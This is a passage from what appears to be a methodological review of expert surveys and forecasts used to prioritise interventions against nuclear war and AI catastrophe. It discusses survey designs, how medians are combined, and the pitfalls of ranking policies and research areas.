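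SSHAC studies do not score experts on calibration questions, which follows from their aim. A score might measure how good an expert's judgment is, but not how many of her colleagues agree with her. Good test questions would also be hard to find, because plants have to withstand shaking that might occur once in 10,000 years or less often, and the eastern United States has few recordings of strong earthquakes. Considering every technically respectable view also makes it easier for a regulator to defend its decision against both plant owners and opponents of nuclear power.

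Cooke and Goossens call this kind of study a census, because it surveys the opinions in a field. They contrast it with "rational consensus", in which everyone agrees on a scoring method beforehand and accepts whatever combination it produces. They object that an accurate picture of what a field believes can be a poor guide to the truth. If most specialists give ranges that are too narrow, a census will tend to pass on their overconfidence. Giving an outlier a weight of 1/100 also weights experts unequally, but by how popular their views are rather than by how well they have judged other questions.

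In his 2005 lecture to earthquake engineers, Aspinall recommended the Classical Model for hazard studies at nuclear sites. He argued that it treats experts equally until they have been tested and produces a record that regulators can check. He thought it could also settle disputes such as how much influence to give a panel member known only as "Expert 5". But he conceded that individual scores are harder to justify for volcanic hazards than in some other fields. The same difficulty surely applies to earthquakes that nobody has recorded.

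Neither side can prove its case with results, because a once-in-10,000-years estimate would take far too long to check. A census is better for someone who needs to know what a field thinks or needs a decision the whole field will accept. A funder who wants to know which intervention works has more reason to score experts, provided the test questions are similar enough to the real ones.

### Which policies would make nuclear war less likely?

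The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest survey of nuclear experts on nuclear risk and how to reduce it. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 110 experts and 41 superforecasters. The experts needed at least five years of relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree. The median participant spent nine hours on two surveys, and participants explained their forecasts in writing.

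The main question was how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster said 1%. The experts disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers ranging from 1% to 18.5%. In a separate sample of the American public, the median was 10%.

All participants then judged six policies:

- a secure crisis communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states;
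- "failsafe reviews", in which each of these states looks for ways its weapons could be used by accident or through a false alarm;
- ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests;
- a treaty to stop producing material for nuclear weapons;
- an end to the US president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike;
- a joint framework for assessing the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, with a moratorium on high-risk uses.

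For each policy, participants estimated how the risk would change if governments adopted it. The organisers told them to count only the effects of the policy itself. For example, an arms control agreement between the United States and Russia might reduce the number of weapons, but news of it would also suggest that relations had improved. Participants were not supposed to lower their forecasts because of better relations that the agreement had not caused. They also estimated how likely governments were to adopt each policy, with and without $500 million for a non-profit team working to bring it about.

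These answers make it possible to estimate how much the money would reduce the risk:

reduction = baseline risk × relative risk reduction × (chance of adoption with funding − chance without it).

| Policy and group | Relative risk reduction | Chance of adoption without funding | Chance of adoption with funding | Reduction in risk from funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis network, experts | 25% | 15% | 25% | 0.125 percentage points |
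| Failsafe reviews, experts | 20% | 15% | 30% | 0.15 percentage points |
| Crisis network, superforecasters | 15% | 10% | 18% | 0.012 percentage points |
| Failsafe reviews, superforecasters | 10% | 7% | 10% | 0.003 percentage points |

By the experts' figures, the network would reduce the risk more than failsafe reviews if governments adopted it, but funding the reviews is a better use of the money because it raises their chance of adoption more. By the superforecasters' figures, funding the network is four times as valuable as funding the reviews. By the same calculation, none of the other four policies exceeds 0.1 points for experts or about 0.002 for superforecasters.

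The disagreement over the baseline risk doesn't affect either group's ranking, because each group multiplies every policy's estimated effect by the same baseline. The groups rank the two policies differently mainly because they disagree about what funding would achieve. The experts thought that $500 million would raise the chance of failsafe reviews by 15 percentage points, while the superforecasters thought the increase would be three points. A funder choosing between the two policies would learn more from investigating that difference than from another debate about the overall risk of war.

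### Why multiplying medians is only a rough guide

The median participant on one question may not be the median participant on another, and the product of several medians can differ from the median of the products. Multiplying the experts' median baseline risk by the median effect of the network gives an absolute reduction of 1.25 percentage points. But when Williams and colleagues calculated each expert's absolute reduction first, the median was 0.85 points. For failsafe reviews, the corresponding figures are 1 and 0.5.

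Using the second set of figures changes the experts' ranking. The network then gives 0.85 × 10% = 0.085 points, and failsafe reviews give 0.5 × 15% = 0.075. Another way to measure the effect of funding is to take the median of each expert's own ratio between the two adoption probabilities, which is 1.4 for the network and 1.5 for failsafe reviews. With these ratios and the original risk figures, both policies come to exactly 0.075 points. The experts' answers are therefore too close to rank the two policies, while the superforecasters' answers favour the network in all three versions.

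An analyst with access to the individual answers should calculate the whole product for each participant before summarising the results. That would also show how many participants favour each policy. The same applies to AI policies, which a later section discusses.

The participants also ranked the policies directly, by where they would most like the $500 million to go. Both groups put the network first on average and failsafe reviews second. The experts' preference for the network could reflect benefits that the calculation leaves out, or their rankings may not have followed from their numbers. Asking for both rankings and numbers reveals such discrepancies, and the organisers can then ask the experts about them.

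Adding up the effects of several policies can also introduce error. If the six policies worked independently, the experts' median figures would imply that adopting all of them would remove about 65% of the risk. When asked directly, the median expert said 50%, which suggests that the policies' effects partly overlap. For superforecasters, independence would imply 36%, but the direct answer was 42%. These figures combine medians too, so the differences may not mean much. But a funder supporting several projects at once still needs to ask about their combined effect.

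### How far can a funder rely on these answers?

About a third of the participants gave at least one forecast that the organisers dropped because it was incoherent or contradicted the written explanation. For instance, some people gave a higher risk of catastrophe both if an event happened and if it didn't than they did overall, which is impossible. These forecasts made up fewer than 5% of the total, but they came from people who had spent hours on the task. An online form that flagged such answers immediately would let participants correct them.

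The panel also included few people from Russia, China or the Koreas, whose governments would have to take part in the most popular policies. The list of policies leaned towards restraint, although some experts believe that larger arsenals deter war. Williams and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate cost-effectiveness, because a war could kill far more than 10 million people. The survey doesn't distinguish between a policy that prevents the worst wars and one that prevents a larger number of smaller wars, though the first could be worth more.

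Superforecasters earned their records mostly on questions that resolved within about six months. There is much less evidence about forecasts that look decades ahead. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, draws on forecasts that a few dozen people made in 1988 and 1997. Both groups estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the 1997 group also forecast changes in national borders. By 2022, the team could score all of these forecasts.

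Specialists in nuclear proliferation forecast it more accurately than other well-educated people, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. When specialists put the chance of a country going nuclear above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists, so their better scores did not come simply from raising more alarms. They also beat a formula that used the true frequency of such events, which nobody could have known in advance. On questions about borders, however, specialists did no better than non-specialists (0.097 against 0.092).

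This is encouraging but limited evidence that expertise can improve forecasts over decades. Four of the 13 forecasters in the 1988 exercise and 11 of the 34 in the 1997 exercise were proliferation specialists. Only three countries on the list became declared nuclear powers: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues also deliberately chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of being accurate. Most importantly for a funder, the forecasters predicted what would happen without estimating how much a policy would change it.

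The forecasters' answers for different periods also tended not to fit together. If the chance of an event in one period is *f* and the risk stays constant, its chance over *T* periods is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*.

If the risk stays constant, a 10% risk over five years implies a 41% risk over 25 years. People who gave a probability of 10% or more for the first five years generally did not raise it enough for the longer periods. The proliferation specialists came closest to the implied figures. Organisers can catch this mistake by asking about more than one time horizon and showing participants what their first answer implies for the others.

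Proliferation specialists in the 1997 group gave an average chance of 11% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, compared with 18% for the other forecasters. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, they would have scored worse (0.85 against 0.73). A single outcome therefore can't show which group judged the risk correctly. Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scores for catastrophes, because these penalize forecasters more heavily for dismissing something that then happens. A forecaster who said 1% instead of 10% before a war would raise her Brier score only from 0.81 to 0.98, but she would double her logarithmic penalty.

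### Finding the step where a policy would help most

An expert asked about the overall risk of war has to work out every step in her head. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a pilot study in which participants answered questions about each step separately. Carnegie held three one-day workshops in 2024, on United States conflicts with North Korea, Russia and China. In total, 36 nuclear specialists, country specialists, forecasters and others took part.

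Each workshop considered four imaginary crises in 2029, all beginning with 25 deaths. Participants estimated the chance that each crisis would escalate from one threshold to the next: 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, its use of a nuclear weapon in the region, the use of a nuclear weapon by the US, and finally a nuclear attack on a US state. They could also add paths that skipped thresholds, such as one from an alert straight to an attack on a US state.

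Participants disagreed enormously, and their estimates of the chance of an attack on a US state in one of the China crises spanned twenty orders of magnitude. This is partly because each estimate multiplies the probabilities of five steps. Someone who gives each step a 10% chance ends up with one in 100,000, while someone who gives each step 1% ends up with one in 10 billion, so a tenfold disagreement at every step becomes a 100,000-fold disagreement about the outcome. Breaking a question into parts can therefore help experts reason but also make their combined answers look far less certain.

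The Carnegie Endowment team looked for conclusions that would hold despite this disagreement. For each step, they calculated the "return on risk reduction investment", which is how much a 1% cut in the step's probability would reduce the chance of an attack on a US state. In effect, this measures the share of the total risk that comes from scenarios that include the step. Two people whose estimates of the total differ by a factor of a million can still agree on this share. If 70% of a participant's estimated risk comes from scenarios in which a nuclear alert leads to regional nuclear use, making that step 1% less likely reduces the total by 0.7%.

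The rankings were fairly consistent across the three workshops. The highest returns came from the later steps, especially the step from American nuclear use to an attack on a US state. But when the organisers told participants which step had the highest return by their own estimates, they often struggled to think of a practical way to make that step less likely. They would probably have made most of their recommendations before the exercise. Hotlines and other communication channels featured prominently in all three workshops, which fits the support for a crisis network in the larger survey.

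The team saw more promise in preventing nuclear alerts early in a crisis. By the participants' figures, if an adversary put its nuclear forces on alert, there was a 40% to 45% chance that it would do so before the crisis caused 100 more deaths. Governments have also gone on nuclear alert several times, so researchers have some cases to study.

The design may have favoured the later steps. Participants had to give a probability for every move to the next threshold but could choose whether to give one for shortcuts that skipped thresholds, which may have encouraged them to imagine crises escalating one step at a time. Some also had trouble with conditional probabilities, even after practising. The organisers regret giving each workshop a different adversary, because they can't tell whether differences in the results came from the adversaries or the participants.

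The measure also treats a 1% cut as equally difficult at every step. A funder would still need to know what each cut would cost and whether governments would cooperate, so the larger survey's questions about adoption and funding usefully complement it.

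## Which AI safety interventions have surveyed experts ranked highest?

Surveyed AI experts have given their highest ratings to tests for dangerous capabilities, outside audits of AI models and the reporting of safety incidents. But researchers have usually asked them only whether they agree that an intervention would help, which is an easier question than the one in the nuclear survey, where participants estimated how much each policy would change the risk of war. Experts also tend to agree with most of the interventions listed, and no rating survey covered all three of the funder's proposals: interpretability research, dangerous-capability evaluations and an incident reporting system.

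### What AI companies should do

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) reports a spring 2023 survey on 50 practices for companies that are trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Schuett and colleagues invited 92 experts from these companies, universities and civil society, and 51 responded, about half of them from the companies. Respondents rated whether the companies should adopt each practice on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" (−2) to "strongly agree" (+2).

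Risk assessments before a model's release and evaluations for dangerous capabilities ranked highest, each with a mean score of 1.9. Third-party audits of models, safety restrictions on their use, and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, each scored 1.8. The mean across all practices was 1.39, and respondents disagreed in only 4.5% of all ratings. Even the least popular practice, telling rival companies before deploying a powerful model, scored 0.4.

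These scores don't rank the leading practices. Seven tied at 98% agreement, meaning all but one of the 51 respondents agreed. Respondents rated whether companies should adopt each practice, not how much it would reduce risk, so they could strongly agree with a cheap precaution that would rarely matter. The median respondent finished the survey in 11 minutes, or about 15 seconds per statement. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording of their statements raised agreement. It is easier to agree that a company should commission outside audits than to agree on who should carry them out and what should happen if a model fails.

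### What a regulator could require

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked more directly about effectiveness. They invited 303 specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination, and 76 completed the survey. Respondents said how far they agreed that each of 27 measures would "effectively reduce" each of four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, weapons and other serious threats to public health, and harmful bias. The table gives the lowest and highest levels of agreement across the four risks for six of the most popular measures.

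| Measure | Share who agreed it would be effective |
|---|---|
| Safety incident reports and security information sharing | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before deployment | 70–86% |
| Third-party audits before deployment | 62–87% |
| Outside assessment of a company's own testing | 63–83% |
| Whistleblower protections | 66–75% |
| Risk-focused governance structures | 59–79% |

Respondents also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together. Almost two-thirds included third-party audits, more than chose any other measure.

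Uuk and colleagues asked respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a capable regulator supervised them. The ratings therefore leave out doubts about politics, which a funder has to consider. The nuclear survey included a question about how likely governments were to adopt each policy. Funders also have to consider compliance, because an incident reporting law achieves little if companies ignore it. Only 8% of the respondents worked in industry, so the panel included few people who would have to carry out the measures.

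An earlier pilot suggests that the results also depend on how the organisers divide up the list of measures. Fifteen people at an AI safety conference rated 37 measures by how effective they would be over the next five years. Incident reports and security information sharing were separate items, and neither made the top five. Uuk and colleagues merged them into one measure for the main survey, where it received the strongest support.

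Company governance measures also did better when bundled. Two of the pilot's five lowest-rated measures were ethics reviews and "dual control", which requires at least two people to make critical decisions. The main survey included ethics boards and multi-party authorisation in "risk-focused governance structures", along with board risk committees, chief risk officers and internal auditors. That bundle became one of the study's eight priority measures. Bundling may explain part of the change, since anyone who likes one part of a bundle has a reason to agree with it, but the two surveys also had different respondents and wording.

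The rating scale probably mattered too. In the pilot, no measure received the top rating, "extremely effective", from a majority of respondents. An expert can strongly agree that a measure would reduce a risk while expecting the reduction to be small.

### Which research deserves money

Both of those surveys were mainly about company practices and regulation. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) come closest to ranking technical research. They divided research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas in 20 categories and invited 515 researchers to rate the areas between December 2024 and March 2025, but only 53 did. Respondents chose the categories that matched their expertise and rated the areas within them, skipping any they didn't know well.

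Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first, on importance, was that solving the area's core problems and putting the solutions into practice "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm", defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The second, on tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25.

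| Rank | Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How new capabilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for scheming, deception, persuasion and situational awareness | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring and oversight of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
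| 5 | Evaluations of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6 | Detecting hidden or unmeasured capabilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 44 | Access control for model weights | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |

Evaluation and monitoring make up most of the top of the list, and theoretical research on how deep learning works is at the bottom. Several kinds of security research scored high on importance but low on tractability. For example, access control, which limits who can reach a model's files, ranked 44th overall but joint third on importance. A government with a billion dollars to spend over ten years should therefore not use the same ranking as a foundation with $10 million to spend over two.

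Testing whether interpretability methods are reliable ranked 13th, but analysing the features and circuits inside a model, which many people would consider the core of interpretability, ranked 60th. The seven people who rated the importance of feature and circuit analysis disagreed strongly. Their ratings had a variance of 2.95, and the maximum for seven ratings on this scale is about 4.6. Some evidently thought it very important and others thought it hardly mattered, so the average rating of 3.43 may not reflect what any of them thought.

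### Why the order is fragile

The top area's perfect importance score is based on three people's answers. If one of them had answered "agree" instead of "strongly agree", the area would have ranked third, and if that person had answered "neutral", it would have ranked sixth. At least one respondent rated the area's tractability but not its importance, and one more importance rating could have been enough to move it out of first place.

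The sixth-ranked area, detecting hidden capabilities, had the most raters (16), and they agreed unusually closely. Even so, if they are treated as a random sample, the published variances imply a 95% range of roughly 17 to 20 for its promise score. Nearly all of the top 15 areas scored in that range. The survey can distinguish the top of the list from the bottom, but not first place from tenth.

O'Brien and colleagues left 29 areas out of their ranking because each had two or fewer ratings of importance or tractability. These included every area in fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, as well as evaluations of whether AI can automate AI research. An area's absence therefore doesn't mean that experts thought it unpromising.

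Multiplying the two averages causes a different problem, because the numbers attached to the answers are arbitrary. Schuett and colleagues numbered the same kind of scale from −2 to +2. With that numbering, access control would score 1.75 × −0.25 ≈ −0.44. The area ranked 76th and last, which studies the mathematics of how training algorithms find solutions, would score −1 × −0.67 ≈ 0.67 and rank above it. That numbering is a poor choice for multiplication, but nothing in the answers makes 1 to 5 correct either. Multiplication makes sense for quantities with a true zero, such as the share of a risk that a policy removes and the change in the policy's chance of adoption.

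Agreement also measures how confident an expert is that an effect is significant, not how large she expects it to be. Suppose she is certain that one research area would cut a risk by 5%, which she considers significant, and thinks another has an even chance of cutting it by 60% or doing nothing. She might answer "strongly agree" for the first and "neutral" for the second, although the second has six times the expected reduction.

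The importance question also assumed success. Solving all the core problems of an ambitious field might be enormously valuable, but $10 million buys only some progress towards that. The tractability question was about whether that progress would be significant and measurable, not what fraction of the problem it would solve. Multiplying the two ratings therefore doesn't estimate how much risk the money would remove.

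Respondents also had no way to say that research would make things worse, since the lowest rating meant only strong disagreement that an area would reduce risk. One respondent worried that research on emerging capabilities, the top-ranked area, might help developers build more dangerous systems, which could cancel out its safety benefits. Such a concern can lower an area's score slightly but can't make it negative.

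Asking people to rate only their own fields helps because a specialist in hardware security may know nothing about evaluations, but it also means that different people rated different areas. All the areas of research on interactions between several AI agents ranked in the top 30. This could be because the research is especially valuable, or because the roughly seven people who rated it were generous. Loyalty to one's field can't explain all the scores, since people who chose the category on the general understanding of deep learning gave three of its four areas the lowest promise scores in the survey.

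Finally, many areas were so broad that raters may have had different kinds of work in mind. The description of the top-ranked area covered forecasting new capabilities, investigating whether making models larger is enough to produce them, and finding mathematical laws for particular tasks. A rater who wanted early warning of dangerous capabilities and one interested in scaling laws could both give it a 5. A funder acting on the result would still have to choose among these kinds of work.

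### Risks with and without "pragmatic mitigations"

The largest of these studies asked about risks instead of interventions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts in 37 countries, run by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. It had three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk, and experts rated only the ones they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

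For each risk, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it could cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once for "business as usual", in which nobody adds new measures against AI risks, and once for a world with "pragmatic mitigations". Under business as usual, their average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, five risks remained above 10% and all 24 remained at or above 5%.

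| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | about 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | about 43% |
| Centralisation of power | 18% | 11% | about 39% |
| AI misalignment | 17% | 9% | about 47% |
| Competitive races | 17% | 7% | about 58% |

Saeri and colleagues told participants only that organisations and governments would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". They kept the description short because a specific figure, such as a percentage of GDP, might have acted as an anchor. They acknowledge that participants may therefore have imagined different sets of policies. For competitive races, one might have pictured an international treaty and another a voluntary pledge by companies, so the survey doesn't establish that races are the easiest of these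 problems to reduce.

The phrase "cost-effective" also partly answers the question, because a measure that does nothing to reduce harm can't be cost-effective. The surveyed experts expect sensible policies to remove roughly half of the catastrophic risk, but Saeri and colleagues state that they did not ask which policies would do so. Participants may also have had different kinds of catastrophe in mind, since a $100 billion loss and a million deaths both met the definition.

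In one question, everyone named the three risks from the full list that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI came eighth on this question but 20th for severity, which only specialists rated. Perhaps people worry more about risks they know less well, or perhaps the severity scale left out something they care about. Either way, who rates an item and how the organisers ask about it can change its rank a lot.

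### Asking without a detailed list

The 17 AI safety experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) were most excited about interpretability, "black box" evaluations (which test a model's behaviour without looking inside it) and governance research. McLean interviewed them for the research organisation FAR AI between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked which research direction or other activity would reduce existential risk the most, how it would do so, and whether it could backfire.

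Open questions let people suggest things the organisers hadn't thought of, and asking for their reasoning shows whether two people who name the same field have the same plan in mind. But the answers are hard to count. McLean changed the questions as he went along and didn't cover every topic with everyone, so someone who didn't mention an idea may still have supported it. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential AI safety organisation that several interviewees criticised, was available to take part.

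A more recent survey had different results. In February 2026, 58 people attending an invitation-only summit on existential risk chose, from a list of 14 fields, up to three that most needed significantly more resources. The most popular were advocacy, policy and governance, advocacy aimed at companies, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth.

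The attendees may still have thought technical research important, because they were judging where extra resources should go, and a field can be vital but already better funded than others. Some of them may also have misunderstood a separate question about whether each type of risk should get more or less attention. A person who assumed a fixed budget would have to give one risk less attention to give another more, while a person who assumed a growing budget could vote to give them all more.

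A critic's more serious objection was that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular set of views. The organisers had also recommended memos arguing for more work on AI-enabled takeovers by humans, such as a permanent dictatorship, and 73% of survey respondents said this risk should get more resources. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, and that attendees' own votes had soon determined which memos were most prominent. The reply weakens the claim that the memos changed people's minds, but not the objection that attendees were chosen partly for their views. The survey is evidence of what one influential network thought in early 2026, so a funder who belongs to that network will learn less from it than an outsider would.

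### Where the lists agree

The table shows what the first three surveys and the interviews imply for the funder's proposals.

| Source | Interpretability | Dangerous-capability evaluations | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues | Not listed | Mean of 1.9 out of 2, joint top | Mean of 1.7 out of 2 |
| Uuk and colleagues | Not listed | Part of risk assessments before deployment, 70–86% agreement | Merged with security information, 70–91% agreement |
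| O'Brien and colleagues | 13th to 60th of 76, depending on the area | 2nd, 3rd and 5th of 76 | Not listed |
| McLean | Among the three favourites | Among the three favourites | Not a separate theme, though governance research was a favourite |

Experts in all of these studies rated dangerous-capability evaluations highly, and those in both surveys of company practices also strongly supported outside audits. This agreement is the most useful result because it holds across different scales and questions. Uncertainty about a few raters in one survey does little to weaken it.

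This agreement is still weaker evidence than four independent findings would be. Uuk and colleagues took many of their 27 measures from an earlier list by Schuett and colleagues, and Schuett reviewed their paper. The research ranking's lead author was one of their respondents. At least eight of their named respondents also co-authored the 2026 Delphi, and many of its co-authors served on its panel. Experts in a small field read the same papers and attend the same meetings, so a shared mistake could appear in every survey.

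Evaluations may also be popular partly because they are easy to picture. For example, a team could spend two years building a test that shows whether a model can help make a weapon. The benefit depends on what companies do with the result, which most respondents did not have to consider. One participant in the pilot survey pointed out that audits are powerful only if someone has defined an acceptable level of risk and will stop the release of models that fail.

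Other differences between the lists come from what the organisers asked. Incident reporting is missing from the research ranking because O'Brien and colleagues left out governance, and interpretability is missing from the two policy surveys because it is a research field, not a company practice. Neither omission is evidence against the idea left out. Wording can also matter when a topic is on every list, as security is. In the survey of company practices, experts gave military-grade information security a fairly high 1.4 out of 2. In the research ranking, they rated several security areas as very important but doubted that $10 million would achieve much.

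The timing of the surveys also matters. Experts rated company practices in 2023 and research areas by early 2025. O'Brien and colleagues noted soon afterwards that models trained to reason at length had raised problems their list did not cover. To estimate what an extra dollar would achieve now, a funder also needs to know how much others have spent on evaluations since the surveys.

None of these studies describes testing its respondents on questions with known answers. Saeri and colleagues say that their participants were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accuracy, and that their percentages summarise beliefs. Those percentages could be compared with events after 2030, but only for the scenario that the world turns out to resemble. Respondents who strongly agreed that an intervention would significantly reduce risk cannot be scored in a similar way, because they did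 not say by how much.

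## How can experts estimate how much an intervention reduces AI risk?

To find out how much experts expect an intervention to help, researchers have asked them how likely a disaster is with and without it. They have also split disasters into steps and asked about each one, or asked experts to compare projects directly.

### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast is the probability of one event, assuming that another happens. If an expert gives a disaster a 4% chance without a safeguard and a 3% chance with it, she expects the safeguard to remove a quarter of the risk.

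Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, used this method to study whether large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, could help someone cause an epidemic. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. Participants answered without any assumptions, then for 13 scenarios in which LLMs had reached some level of ability. In separate questions, they assumed that AI had made it much easier for non-experts to produce a virus and estimated the risk with and without safeguards. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives these medians for the experts:

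| Assumption | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| An LLM matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards were meant to stop people from tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules, and the screening law would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. By the median estimates, the two measures together would remove 68% of the risk in that scenario and nearly 90% of the increase that AI had caused. The 0.4% figure is for the whole package, so a funder can't use it alone to decide which part to pay for.

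The 0.3% figure is not the risk in a world without AI. An expert who makes no assumptions should average over the cases in which an LLM matches the virologists and the cases in which none does. If *p* is her probability that one will,

0.3% = *p* × 1.5% + (1 − *p*) × the risk if none does.

The last term can't be negative, so *p* can be at most 20%. An expert who gave both median answers must therefore have thought the test result unlikely, and most participants did not expect it until after 2030. But when the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3 model, they found that it had already matched the virologists by April 2025. The expert should then have raised her estimate from 0.3% towards 1.5%, according to her own conditional forecast. New evidence can also change people's views of what a capability implies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well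 Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk after seeing the results of a laboratory trial.

### When a good policy looks harmful

An expert's forecasts of AI risk with and without a policy may differ for reasons the policy did not cause, because the conditions that lead governments to adopt it may also be linked to risk. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe without an incident reporting law is equally likely to be 10% or 2%, and the law would cut it by a quarter in either case. If the risk is high, governments are alarmed and have an 80% chance of passing the law. If the risk is low, the chance is only 20%. A forecaster who knew all this would put the risk at 6.3% if the law passes and 3.6% if it doesn't, so the law would appear to nearly double the risk even though it reduces it.

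The organisers of the nuclear survey tried to avoid this problem by telling participants to count only the effects of the policy itself. Another way is to ask experts to imagine that a coin toss decided whether the law passed. The biorisk scenarios have a similar weakness. If an LLM matches top virologists by early 2026, AI is probably advancing quickly in other ways too, and those advances may account for part of the rise to 1.5%.

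Experts' overall forecasts also reflect the policies they expect. Suppose an expert puts the overall risk at 8%. She thinks a restriction on AI releases has a 50% chance of becoming law and would remove 40% of the risk. If the law's chance of passing doesn't depend on how high the risk is, her figures imply a 10% risk without it and 6% with it. An analyst who took 40% off the 8% would count part of the benefit twice.

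### How large is the risk to begin with?

Two people can agree on an intervention's relative risk reduction and still value it very differently. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one group of participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while a sceptical group put it at 0.12%. An intervention that removed 5% of the risk would lower the first group's estimate by 1 percentage point and the second group's by 0.006 points.

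Much of the risk may depend on how fast AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports answers from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which it surveys repeatedly, for the period from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Participants estimated the chance of a catastrophe, related to AI, that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. They considered one scenario in which AI is merely a capable assistant and another in which, by 2030, it matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical tasks. These were the experts' medians:

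| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute says only that these scenarios help to "partially identify" how much risk rapid progress adds. In their written reasons, participants agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before a larger one killed a tenth of the world's population.

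The speed of AI progress won't change how interventions rank if their relative effects are the same whether progress is slow or rapid. But slow research may arrive too late to help if AI improves quickly. Suppose the risk by 2100 is 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. Suppose also that an interpretability programme would remove 10% of that risk with slow progress but only 1% with rapid progress, while a programme of dangerous-capability evaluations would remove 3% in either case. If the two scenarios are equally likely, evaluations prevent more risk (0.18 percentage points against 0.15). If slow progress has an 80% chance, interpretability prevents more (0.18 against 0.11). A funder therefore needs experts to estimate the effect separately for each scenario, and needs a view on how likely each scenario is.

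The estimate also depends on which harm experts are asked about. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. An incident reporting system might prevent many such events without much reducing the chance of a far larger catastrophe.

Some organisers ask about intermediate outcomes instead of distant catastrophes. In 2023 the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, held a workshop on which policies would most reduce AI risk. Participants estimated the probability that more than ten organisations would be at the forefront of AI in 2030. The median was 51% or 68%, depending on policies for AI hardware. Such a forecast can be checked within a few years, but it does not show how much safer a world with fewer leading developers would be. Only five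 or six people answered each question on average, and Metaculus describes the forecasts as having "low to moderate resilience".

### Splitting a harm into steps

In a risk model, an analyst divides a harm into steps, asks experts about each one and combines the answers. A simple model of cybercrime is

expected annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack.

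If a safeguard halves an attack's chance of success and changes nothing else, it halves the damage, whatever the other three numbers are. Experts can therefore disagree by a factor of a hundred about the number of attackers and still agree on the percentage by which the safeguard reduces risk.

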